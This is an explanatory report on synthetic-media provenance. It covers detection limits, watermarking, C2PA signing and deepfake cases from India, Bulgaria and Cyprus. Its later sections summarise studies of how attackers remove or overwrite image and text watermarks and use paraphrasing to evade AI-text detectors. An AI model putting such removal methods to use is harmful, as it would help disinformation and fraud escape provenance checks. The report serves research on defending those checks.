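# Provenance strategies that assume AI detection will eventually fail

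## Detection, watermarks and signed provenance

Synthetic media are images, recordings, video and text that AI systems generate or substantially alter. Many government and platform rules on synthetic media assume that someone can tell them from authentic material, either by examining them or by reading a hidden mark the AI system left. Three strategies don't depend on this assumption. The first is to sign authentic content so that viewers can check its provenance, the record of where it came from and how people changed it. The second is to hold people responsible for the harm their falsehoods do, whatever tools they used. The third is to change what people expect of material that arrives with no proof of origin.

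On 28 April 2026, the day before the second phase of voting in the Indian state of West Bengal, Agnimitra Paul, a candidate of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), shared a 36-second clip styled as a news bulletin. It appeared to show the state's education minister, Bratya Basu of the rival Trinamool Congress, accepting money, smiling and signing a document. Das (2026), in *AI Video Shared As WB Edu Minister Bratya Basu Taking Bribe* for the fact-checking site BOOM, reported that the clip was fake. Basu's fingers merged with the pages he was turning, and his pen changed shape. Two commercial voice-analysis tools rated the audio as AI-made, and a partner organisation, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, found that the video contained a hidden watermark that Google's AI products place in their output. Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, searched for the broadcaster named on screen and found no channel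 with that logo.

Such a clip raises the questions of whether AI made it, where it came from, and who answers for the harm if it is false. The fact-checkers established that AI made the Basu video, but only partly established where it came from. Google's tools had produced it and no real broadcaster had aired it, but neither site traced its maker, and another account had posted it a day before Paul did. The hidden mark didn't help determine who answers for the harm. The maker is unknown, and Paul's caption referred to allegations that deserved an impartial investigation. Whether a candidate owes a minister anything for passing on such a video is a legal question that nothing in the file can settle. The mayor of Pazardzhik in Bulgaria faced the same difficulty in July 2026. OECD's *Bulgarian Mayor Victim of AI-Generated Deepfake Corruption Video* (2026) reports that an anonymous account had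 spread a fake video of the mayor accepting a bribe, and that the mayor had to ask police and prosecutors to find out who was behind it.

In Cyprus, checking a covertly filmed video for signs of AI settled very little. In January 2026 an X account in the name of "Emily Thompson" posted eight minutes of footage in which associates of President Nikos Christodoulides discussed ways round the limits on campaign donations. The Irish Times' *Secret video sparks corruption storm in Cyprus as it assumes EU presidency* (2026) reported that the government did not deny the footage was authentic but called the editing malicious. The president's chief of staff, who appeared in the footage, stepped down while denying any impropriety. Local fact-checkers found no sign of AI in the faces, but one of them told the newspaper Politis that this did not rule out selective cuts and omissions. *Cyprus*, a case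 report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes the account as a false persona cultivated for several years, with a profile picture that showed strong signs of AI generation. Black Cube, a private intelligence firm, later confirmed that it was involved but declined to name its client.

### What each tool can check

A detector is a tool that judges from the content alone whether AI made or altered it. Its main attraction is that nobody has to prepare the content before it circulates, so a fact-checker can run a detector on any file, including one whose maker hoped to hide. Developers typically train detectors on authentic and AI-made examples to recognise the statistical traces that generation leaves behind. Detectors usually give their judgement as a score, and they have an error rate, which includes false positives, where the tool reports authentic content as AI-made.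 A detector does not reveal who made or posted the content.

A watermark is a hidden signal that software places in content when it is made and that a matching reader can later detect. In an image, the software shifts pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the reader recovers the pattern, in robust designs even after some editing. The signal may carry an identifying number or only show that a mark is present. The AI company has to add the mark before the content circulates, and anyone checking it later needs access to the right reader. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards institute, notes that users may have to try a different reader for each developer. The mark in the Basu video was SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI now uses as well. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her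 Stuck Cub* (2026) traced an animal-rescue clip to OpenAI's tools by reading a SynthID watermark with the company's Verify service. A positive reading is strong evidence that AI made the content, unless someone has forged the mark, and it usually points to the company whose tools were used. A negative reading is much less informative, because the file may be authentic, it may come from a model that applies no mark or a company whose reader the checker did not try, or somebody may have removed the mark.

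A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file and compared with a database of codes for known items. It adds nothing to the file. The code comes from a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same file. With an exact hash, changing one pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash works from a simplified version of the picture, so a resized or recompressed copy gives the same code or a similar one. Platforms use fingerprints to catch copies of images they already know to be illegal. A match connects a file to an earlier copy and to whatever the database holder recorded about it, which can help show where the file came from. A newly made fake matches nothing, because nobody has yet added it to the database. An AI company could in principle store everything its models generate and offer to compare files against it, an idea that NIST mentions and that researchers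 have hardly studied. Perceptual hashes also produce accidental matches, so *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends that a person review each match.

Signed provenance is a record of origin and edits that somebody attaches to the content and protects with a digital signature, which lets anyone check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. The signer holds two large numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a photograph, a newspaper's software computes an exact hash of the photograph and its record, then uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature, which travels with the file. A reader's software recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if anyone has altered a pixel of the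 photograph or a word of the record, or if a forger made the signature without the private key.

An impostor could still publish a public key under the newspaper's name, because a key is only a number. To prevent this, a recognised authority can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given signer or device. Web browsers already rely on certificates. According to an explainer from C2PA, an authority checked that the applicant controlled the address c2pa.org before issuing a certificate for it. A browser has a trust list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, and it warns the user about a site whose certificate comes from anywhere else.

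C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the main open standard for applying this machinery to media. The standard binds a signed record, called a manifest, to the file, and users see it under the name Content Credentials. Someone with a key and a certificate has to sign the content before it circulates. Anyone with checking software can then see who signed it and whether the file has changed, provided the manifest is still attached. Social media platforms often strip such data from uploads. The manifest gives information about where the content came from, but it shows whether AI was used only to the extent that the signer chose to record it. NIST compares the signature to a notary's stamp, which shows that the signer made a statement, though the statement may be wrong. Young and colleagues likewise warn that valid provenance does not prove that the content is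 true.

Responsibility for harm is determined through courts, contracts and platform rules, not by detection, watermarks or signed provenance. A signature can help identify a person to investigate first, but people who forge bribery videos have little reason to sign them.

### From spotting fakes to certifying authentic material

The idea of certifying authentic footage is older than convincing AI video. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, traces it to about 2011, when people kept dismissing real footage from places like Syria as false. Gregory's human rights organisation, WITNESS, and the Guardian Project, a software group, built their own apps for trustworthy capture, now called ProofMode, to counter such denials whether or not they involved AI. They argued that every camera should have such a mode and put the case to large technology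 companies, including Apple in about 2016 or 2017, but Gregory thinks they were too early.

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Chesney and Citron listed fake videos of public officials taking bribes among the harms to expect, and doubted that detection software would keep pace. They also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, and argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. They were not especially hopeful about certification either, because the systems of the time served particular products and would be of limited use until one became ubiquitous and the dominant platforms built it in.

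On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA (2021) to write common standards for certifying the source and history of media. WITNESS joined later, which links the industry standard to the earlier human rights work. Microsoft's researchers had begun with a prototype for certifying news reports. As generative AI spread, companies also used the standard to label AI output, and much of the policy debate moved to marking synthetic media.

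In the position paper *On-Device Watermarking*, Kherraz (2025) argued that marking AI output is the wrong approach for pictures and sound, because it has to work across every model in the world, while authentic recordings all begin at a physical sensor that a manufacturer could equip to sign them. Kherraz added that camera makers are few and governments know how to regulate them. Kherraz made an exception for text, which no sensor captures, and thought research on AI watermarks should focus there. In January 2026 Young and colleagues wrote that a priority "must be certifying reality itself" and predicted that attention would swing from synthetic content back to authentic content. In the same study they advised AI companies to combine signed provenance with watermarks on what their systems generate, although people sometimes read the study as opposing the marking of AI output. By September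 2026 Apple had announced an iPhone camera that signs at the sensor.

### Three versions of the premise

These strategies assume that viewers will be unable to tell, from the content or any watermark in it, whether AI made it. People mean at least three different things by this, and the evidence for them varies widely.

The narrowest claim, that detection fails against a determined adversary, is already well supported. Young and colleagues hold that sophisticated actors can remove even state-of-the-art hidden watermarks, and they expect the most advanced attackers, such as states, to be able to undermine watermarks, fingerprints and signed manifests. Such attacks affect signing differently from watermarking. Stripping a watermark leaves a file that looks like any authentic file, whereas stripping a manifest leaves a file with no proof of origin. To pass a fake off as signed, the attacker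 needs a stolen key or a device that can be tricked into signing it.

No attack is needed when a model never applied a watermark. NIST explains that most watermarking is extra software that runs alongside a model, so anyone who has the code that runs the model can switch it off, usually without retraining. Kherraz adds that even a treaty binding all the major providers would leave people free to host their own models, and would tempt some small countries to attract AI companies with laxer rules. People can already produce content without watermarks, but a detector might still catch an unmarked fake.

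The broadest claim is that detection will fail for everyone as generators improve. Developers train generative models to match the statistics of real content, and a closer match leaves less for a detector to find. This forecast alone does not apply to watermarks, because they are added deliberately and a flawless image can carry one as easily as a clumsy image can. Detection fails completely only if the forecast comes true and the watermark is also missing or removed. That had not happened in every case in 2026, since the Basu clip and the bear cub clip both still carried readable marks.

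Liability for harm requires proof that the event did not happen, which can come from outside the file, and somebody to hold responsible. It does not depend on any of the three claims, because a false bribery video injures a minister just as much if an actor and a film crew made it. Finding somebody to hold responsible is harder than proving the event did not happen. Chesney and Citron warned that civil suits are no remedy when victims cannot tie a fake to its creator, and that the platform may be the only practical target when the poster is abroad or carefully anonymous.

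The case for signing authentic content depends, at most, on the claim about models that don't watermark their output. Once those models are in general use, the absence of a watermark is no longer evidence of authenticity, and photographers who want to be believed have to offer positive evidence that their images are real. The strategy may not need even that claim, since signatures would have helped with the Syrian footage at a time when hardly anyone could generate a convincing video.

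Teaching the public to doubt unsigned material depends more than the other strategies on the broad forecast that detection will fail generally. While detectors and watermarks still catch a fair share of fakes, this teaching leads people to disbelieve honest witnesses with ordinary phones and makes it easier for liars to dismiss real recordings as fake. Narrower habits are justified even if detection fails only in some cases. A bank clerk who receives a video call asking for an urgent transfer has good reason to call back on a known number as soon as determined fraudsters can beat detection, even if it still works on most other videos.

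The same strategies might apply to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages, buying goods or filing forms. An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. A shop that receives an order from an agent can ask whether AI placed it, where it came from and who pays if it was a mistake. Inspection is even less promising here than with video, because an agent's order may match a human customer's character for character. Signing would have to take the form of a delegation credential, a signed statement of what the principal has authorised the agent to do. Liability would have to fall on the principal, the agent's developer or a business in between, and expectations would become rules about which requests a shop or bank accepts from a party it cannot identify. It is unclear which of these strategies work as well for actions as they do for content.

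## Why detection is expected to fail

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) formalized the forecast that detectors will fail for everyone as generators improve. They proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, including detectors not yet built. The limit depends only on how much AI output differs statistically from human output, and it falls as that difference shrinks. They studied text, but the proof works for any two sources, so it also covers images and recordings.

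### A ceiling on every detector

A detector gives each item a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which an item counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI-made items but produces more false positives. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

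The total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. A property such as having a semicolon in the first sentence may be more common in human texts or in AI texts. TV is the largest difference in frequency that any property can show, however complicated the property. It is 0 when the two sources produce exactly the same mix of texts, and 1 when no text could come from both.

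A detector's verdict on a text is also a property of that text. So if TV is 0.2 and a detector flags 5% of human texts, it can flag at most 25% of AI texts. More generally, the share of AI texts that a detector catches cannot exceed its false positive rate plus TV. Adding up this limit over all possible false positive rates gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2 this comes to 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank an AI text above a human one only about two times in three. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. To catch 90% of AI-written essays while accusing no more than 1% of honest students, a university would need a TV of at least 0.89 between human and AI essays.

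Critics of the paper by Sadasivan and colleagues accept its bound, but it is much less certain that total variation (TV) shrinks as models improve. The researchers tested this in two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after sorting its vocabulary into five crude groups to make the estimate feasible. TV again fell with size. Both set-ups are very different from current systems, and the researchers concede that estimating the true TV between bodies of text is extremely hard. The trend also may not hold for ordinary chatbots, because developers train them to be helpful and polite as well as to predict human writing, which can give them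 a recognisable style.

Someone who wants to avoid detection can move away from a chatbot's default style by training a model to mimic a particular group of people, or by having a second model paraphrase the text. In the paper's tests, paraphrasing cut the AUROC of detectors that work without special training from 0.965 to 0.252. A trained detector from OpenAI caught every AI text at a 1% false positive rate before paraphrasing, and 60% after.

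The bound largely does not limit watermark detection, because a watermark can bring the total variation distance between marked text and human writing close to 1. The bound becomes a problem only if somebody can remove the watermark.

### What a longer record changes

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound is too pessimistic for many real cases because it assumes that the detector sees only one item. Suppose that 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have some feature, and that the posts don't otherwise differ. TV is then 0.2, and a detector that sees one post will guess right 60% of the time. If it sees 100 independent posts from one author, it can count how many have the feature. The count will be about 60 for an AI and 40 for a human, so the detector will be right about 98% of the time.

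The general result is that the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, unless the two sources are exactly identical. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and encyclopedia passages. A simple classifier that saw two texts from the same source reached an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.73 with one. (If 0.73 had been the best anyone could do with one text, a second could have raised it to about 0.96 at most, so some of the gain probably came from retraining the classifier on pairs.)

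This reply is strongest for an account's whole history. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot, from which an investigator can collect hundreds of posts. The argument assumes that one source wrote all of them, so it fails if a person writes most posts and uses AI for a few. The posts also need to be reasonably independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the proof to related samples and find that the detector needs more of them, because a tenth post on the same topic adds less information than a post on a new one.

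The reply that detection improves with more independent samples does little to help with a single clip. A minute of video contains more than a thousand frames, but they are far from independent because they show the same scene from the same recording or generation run. Identifying an account as fake doesn't establish that its clips are AI-generated either. In the Cyprus case, the account was a false persona, but the faces in its video showed no sign of AI.

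### The watermark theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the main theoretical result on watermarks, proving that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions about the attacker. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as light editing.

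The argument starts from what an attacker wants. A student handing in an AI-written essay needs an unmarked essay that would get the same grade, and it doesn't have to make the same points as the marked one. The premises are as follows:

- The attacker can judge whether an output is as good an answer to the original request as the marked output was.
- The attacker can make small random changes, and these preserve quality at least some fixed fraction of the time.
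- Chains of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and a long enough chain ends at a point that no longer depends on where it began.

The theorem implies that an attacker can turn a watermarked output into one of equal quality that the detector will probably class as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even to know which watermark the company used. After enough changes, the output is in effect a random draw from all the good answers. Because the attacker makes these changes without the key, the key has no influence on which answer is drawn. Any usable watermark must also leave most good answers unmarked, since otherwise it would flag human work. The detector therefore flags the final output only about as often as it flags human work. With a false positive rate of 10%, the simple version of the theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds about 45% of the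 time, and a fuller version with stronger assumptions raises that to nearly 90%.

The premise about quality may not hold in practice. Zhang and colleagues defend it with the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which they say they hold "without formal proof". *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the premise for text by comparing human judgements of 795 edited texts with the verdicts of automatic judges. The best judge had an F1 score, which combines wrongful approvals and missed ones, of 77.4%. Over hundreds of edits such errors add up, and the attacker ends with a worse text or gets stuck. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) points out that checking the quality of computer code means running it, which can make the general attack too resource-intensive to be realistic. However, the same paper argues that obfuscation (rewriting a program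 so that it is hard to read but still works) defeats one common family of code watermarks.

The premise about small changes fails when a request has exactly one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Zhang and colleagues reply that no watermark could fit into such an answer anyway. The worry that good answers may form separate groups is harder to dismiss. Two good stories with different plots may have no chain of good drafts between them, because the drafts in the middle would mix both plots and make little sense.

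Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether long chains of edits erase all traces of the original text. They took two texts written for the same request, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result had come from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the theorem's guarantee had not taken effect even after as many edits as they could practically run. A text can lose its watermark and still resemble the original, so they also measured removal directly. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, and about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped. The adjusted rate ranged from zero to almost half, depending on the watermark and the kind of edit.

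These figures come from three text watermarks, ten volunteer reviewers and the language models of early 2025. Better models are better judges of quality, so Zhang and colleagues predicted that progress in AI would help attackers more than defenders. The 10% therefore probably understates what the same approach could do now, though it is hard to say by how much.

Even if every premise holds, the theorem does not show that removing a watermark takes little computation. It limits the number of steps only in terms of the time a chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, and nobody can calculate that time for realistic text. The theorem would hold even if that time were enormous. Zhang and colleagues describe their own attack as "not very efficient" and value it for its generality, although it did remove all five text and image watermarks they tried. They think weak watermarks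 remain useful against people who make little effort. They also say that in many cases of disinformation, verifying the source of the material matters more than establishing whether AI made it.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage a hidden signal can survive, without the earlier assumptions about quality and random changes. Three members of the earlier team also worked on this paper. For watermarks that encode a string of bits, with damage striking each bit independently, it proves that once an attacker can alter more than half of the bits, no scheme can both survive and avoid flagging unmarked content. Below half, suitable codes exist. (If each position can hold one of q symbols, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or three quarters when q is 4.) The limit is relevant in practice, since an ordinary image edit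 reached the halfway point for one recent watermark. But it applies only to watermarks built in this way, and only to independent damage.

The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) reports that recent work treats watermark robustness as dependent on the threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and do. This seems right to me, because a platform worried about careless users and an election authority worried about a foreign state should expect different results from the same watermark.

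### False alarms when fakes are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of authentic ones (its false positive rate). By the bound above, this is possible only if synthetic and authentic items differ by a TV of at least 0.9. If the detector checks 10,000 items and 1 in 100 is synthetic, it catches 95 of the 100 synthetic items and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 authentic ones. Of its 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16%.

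The result depends heavily on how common synthetic items are, as the same detector shows on 100,000 items:

| Synthetic items | Caught | False positives | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

Higher sensitivity hardly helps when synthetic items are rare. If 1 in 100 items is synthetic, a detector that catches every one of them but also flags 5% of the other items would be right in only 17% of its alarms. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would raise that share to about half. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that, unless the false positive rate is very small, some professors who run a detector on hundreds of essays will accuse innocent students.

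A negative result from this detector is more reassuring. When 1 in 100 items is synthetic, the detector clears 9,410 of the 10,000 items, and only 5 of those are synthetic. But 99% of the items were authentic to begin with, so most of that reassurance comes from the low base rate.

### Detectors on content in circulation

Few detectors reach 95% and 5% on material unlike their training data. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) compiles results for face-forgery detectors from 2018 to 2022 on a standard benchmark. Xception, a widely used model, had an average AUROC of 0.945 on data like its training set and 0.772 on other collections. None of the detectors listed reached 0.8 on the other collections.

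Those collections were still academic, whereas *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered fakes that were circulating in 2024, from social media and from users of a detection platform. It contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score does about as well as chance. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts, and according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none reached 90% accuracy.

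Generators have changed a great deal since then, and published detectors did no better in 2026. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve of them on 10,000 images from a 2026 competition set, 3,610 real and 6,390 fake. AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. Five detectors did better than chance, two were indistinguishable from it, and five did worse, meaning they tended to give real images higher "fake" scores. At a 5% false positive rate, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. If 1 image in 100 were fake, fewer than 3% of even the best detector's alarms at that rate would be right. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers first came close to most of the published results they tried to reproduce on the older test data. The detectors failed to transfer to new content, and one retrained on current generators might do considerably better for a while.

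Reposting makes detection harder because platforms compress video on upload, and repeated compression strips out the subtle traces that many detectors rely on. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) describes this problem and introduces a benchmark of 10,000 videos built to include it. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated reposting with fake crisis footage from nine generators by re-encoding the clips, lowering their resolution and frame rate, and adding a news badge. The seven conventional detectors were already weak on the original clips, and the changes affected them differently. ForgeLens fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, while DeCoF rose slightly from 59.9% to 62.3%. So a newsroom can't assume that the detector that scores best on clean files will also score best on reposted ones.

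The same study tested multimodal language models that the researchers had fine-tuned to spot fakes. As the simulated reposting went on, these models increasingly answered "real" regardless of the input. This could mislead fact-checkers, because a confident "real" verdict on a much-reposted clip would be almost no evidence that the clip is genuine.

### Human judges

People do not do much better. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 participants judged 18 real video clips and 18 made with three AI tools, including Google's Veo 3. They were right 60% of the time on average. They did better on historical and film scenes than on nature footage, which they often took for AI.

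*DF26* (2026) tested a generator whose clips people could hardly distinguish from real ones. Participants called its clips fake 25.2% of the time and genuine videos fake 24.0% of the time. The comparison is fair because the generator started from the first frames of those same genuine videos. This was the hardest generator in the study, so the result doesn't describe AI video in general. But it shows that, for some video and some human viewers, there is already almost no gap left for a judge to use, which is the situation the bound describes. Software may still find traces that people miss.

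The errors people make also vary with the material. Earlier studies reviewed in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) found that people generally tended to answer "real" and judged some AI-made faces human more often than faces in actual photographs. With the nature clips, people tended to answer "AI-generated" instead. A public that hears more about AI may well become more suspicious without becoming more accurate, which would do the most harm to trust in authentic footage.

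*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), which studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious items together, offers some more encouraging evidence. It cites experiments in which training helped people spot synthetic faces, as well as Groh and colleagues (2022), who found that people and machines make different mistakes and that crowds can do better when they see a machine's verdict. Most of the experiments it reviews ask people to judge a fixed item, whereas a forum user can look for an earlier copy or ask where the item was first posted.

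### Detectors as one signal among several

The case for keeping detectors rests on combining their results with other evidence. If the detector that is right in 16% of its alarms flags an item, and a second test with the same error rates also flags it, the probability that the item is synthetic rises to about 78%, provided the two tests err independently. Detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice a second detector adds less, and a different kind of evidence is usually worth more. The fact-checkers who examined the Basu video combined several kinds of evidence, and the voice tools alone would have been a weak basis for calling it fake.

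Detectors are also more useful to fact-checkers and courts than to platforms. Fact-checkers and courts examine items that somebody already doubts, so the share of fakes may be closer to 1 in 2 than 1 in 100. At that share, most of the items a detector flags would be fake, even with the same error rates. Fact-checkers and courts can also ask for the original file, which avoids some of the damage from reposting.

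Erokhin and Komendantova conclude that no single countermeasure is enough and recommend combining provenance, watermarks, detectors and human oversight. They treat detection cues based on image frequencies as "one signal among several" because an attacker can deliberately suppress them. They still favour keeping detectors, because a missing watermark or signature doesn't prove manipulation, and for most files in circulation an examiner has little besides detection to rely on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*, written around the 2024 elections, had already argued for a tiered defence of this kind, with research on detection alongside watermarks and laws against particular harms.

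Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence provenance results, and that companies give forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. The same division makes sense for detectors, because an investigator can treat a score of 70% as a reason to look further, while a viewer who sees it as a label under a video is likely to treat it as conclusive.

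## What studies of watermark removal and forgery found

A watermark can give an investigator much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because the AI company deliberately makes its output different from other content. The strength of that evidence depends on how the watermark carries its signal and whether anyone has tampered with it.

### How a mark carries a signal

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but a watermarking model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone who holds the key can check whether the words match it.

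In a simplified version, the key divides the candidate words at each such point into a matching half and a non-matching half. A human writer without the key will pick a matching word half the time by chance, so a human text with 100 of these choices should contain about 50 matches, with a standard deviation of 5. If the watermarking software favours matching words and its text contains 70, that is four standard deviations above the number expected by chance. The probability of a human text containing 70 or more matches is about 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. A university that checked 100,000 human essays against this threshold would wrongly flag about four, whereas a detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 5,000.

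By the same arithmetic, short texts give weaker evidence of a watermark. If a passage has only 20 such choices and 14 of them match, an unmarked text would have at least that many matches by luck about 6% of the time. For 140 matches out of 200, the chance is about 1 in 130 million. Editing also weakens the evidence. If an editor replaces half of the 100 chosen words without knowing the key, the expected number of matches falls from 70 to 60, and about 3% of unmarked texts would reach 60 by luck.

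Claude's watermark is subtler than the toy example because it changes only the source of the randomness and does not favour "grey" over "overcast" in general. Detection still depends on finding more agreement with the key than chance would produce.

Images have more room than text for a hidden signal. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, explains that digital images are full of noise the eye can't see, while almost any change to a sentence is noticeable. Some image schemes, including Google's SynthID, add their pattern to the finished picture, using one neural network to write the mark and another to read it. Others use a key to choose the random noise that many image generators start from and refine step by step into a picture. Detection software then runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and compares it with the key.

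Most image watermarking schemes embed a message made of bits, and researchers measure damage to it by bit accuracy, the share of bits that the decoder recovers correctly. An unmarked picture gives about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Getting 70 bits of a 100-bit message right by chance is very unlikely, so an attacker who wants to hide the mark completely has to push bit accuracy close to 50%. Making the message unreadable takes much less damage. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) note in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that schemes with error correction typically can't decode the message once accuracy drops below about 90%, even though it would still be obvious that the picture was marked.

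### Removing marks from images

Researchers have been breaking watermarks for about as long as AI companies have promoted them. The University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* describes how computer scientists there broke all the methods available in 2023, soon after Google released a test version of SynthID. Later studies are more useful because they report how much the attack degraded the image and what the attacker had to know.

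Bulychev and colleagues conclude that attackers remove watermarks more effectively when they know which watermarking method was used. They compared results from similar benchmarks and "Erasing the Invisible", a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference. The contest included attackers who did not know the method and others who knew the method but not its key. To test whether an attacker could identify the method, Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to name it from the picture alone, without the key or access to the watermark reader. It was right between 88% and 95% of the time. Software may therefore recognise a mark that people can't see, and keeping the method secret offers little protection, at least for the eight schemes they tested.

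One attack adds a second watermark over the existing one. Across 96 combinations of image collection, original mark and added mark, the results depended heavily on the original watermarking scheme. For three of the eight schemes (StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal), detection fell to near zero, with less than half the visual damage caused by the strongest earlier attacks. Detection rates for two others, ZoDiac and RoSteALS, stayed at or above 50% whichever watermark was added.

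Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, assumed an attacker who knows less: one who doesn't know the scheme, can't query its reader and has only a public image model. They tested their attack, MarkNull, on nine schemes with 100 images each. Across the eight schemes that carry a message, average bit accuracy fell from 99.8% to 53.1%. For the ninth, Tree-Ring, which only signals that a mark is present, the detection rate fell from 100% to 43%. MarkNull also had the best average score for picture quality among the nine attacks compared.

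Accuracy varied by scheme. It was about 65% on VINE and about 42% on Gaussian Shading, so the 53.1% average looks closer to guessing, which would give 50%, than either result does. For a 100-bit message, at least 65 bits would match by chance in only about 1 in 570 unmarked pictures. A detector with a 1% false positive rate could therefore still find such a mark, although it could not recover the message.

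Two studies disagree about how well UnMarker works, an attack published in 2025 that its developers presented as universal. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) reports that it removed the watermark from all 186 images tested, and that all 100 outputs in a separate sample stayed within the study's limit on visible change. Cao and colleagues found it largely ineffective, with average bit accuracy still at 91.8% after the attack. Both teams tested it on the PRC scheme, where Cao and colleagues still read 91.5% of the bits correctly. The results may differ partly because the teams measured different things, since a strict detector can reject a watermark even when most of its bits are intact. The teams also used different images, and it is hard to say from these two papers how strong UnMarker is.

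| Attack and study | What the attacker knew | Schemes | What was left of the marks | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker, Goonatilake and Ateniese | No key, no access to the reader | 1 | Reader found none in 186 pictures | All 100 sampled outputs within the limit |
| UnMarker, Cao and colleagues | No key, no access to the reader | 9 | 91.8% average bit accuracy; Tree-Ring detected in 46% | Score of 3.02 |
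| MarkNull, Cao and colleagues | Neither the scheme nor the key, no access to the reader | 9 | 53.1% average bit accuracy; Tree-Ring detected in 43% | Score of 3.93 |
| Second watermark, Bulychev and colleagues | The scheme, known or inferred, but not the key | 8 | Near-zero detection for some, over 50% for two | Under half the damage of the strongest earlier attacks |

The quality scores in the middle rows come from one composite measure and are comparable only with each other.

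Some attacks still ruin the picture when they remove its watermark. In one of Goonatilake and Ateniese's tests, the NFPA attack removed the mark from all 150 pictures but kept only 6 within the limit on visible change. Cao and colleagues also gave NFPA the lowest quality score of the nine attacks. Another method in Goonatilake and Ateniese's study barely changed the pictures but removed the mark from only 1 of 150. MarkNull's results suggest that attackers can now remove a mark without ruining the picture, though most of the evidence comes from academic watermarks on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model released in 2022.

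### Traces that removal leaves behind

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that most studies don't test this, and check only whether the watermark can still be detected. For each of six removal attacks, they trained a separate detector on pictures that had and had not been through the attack. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures.

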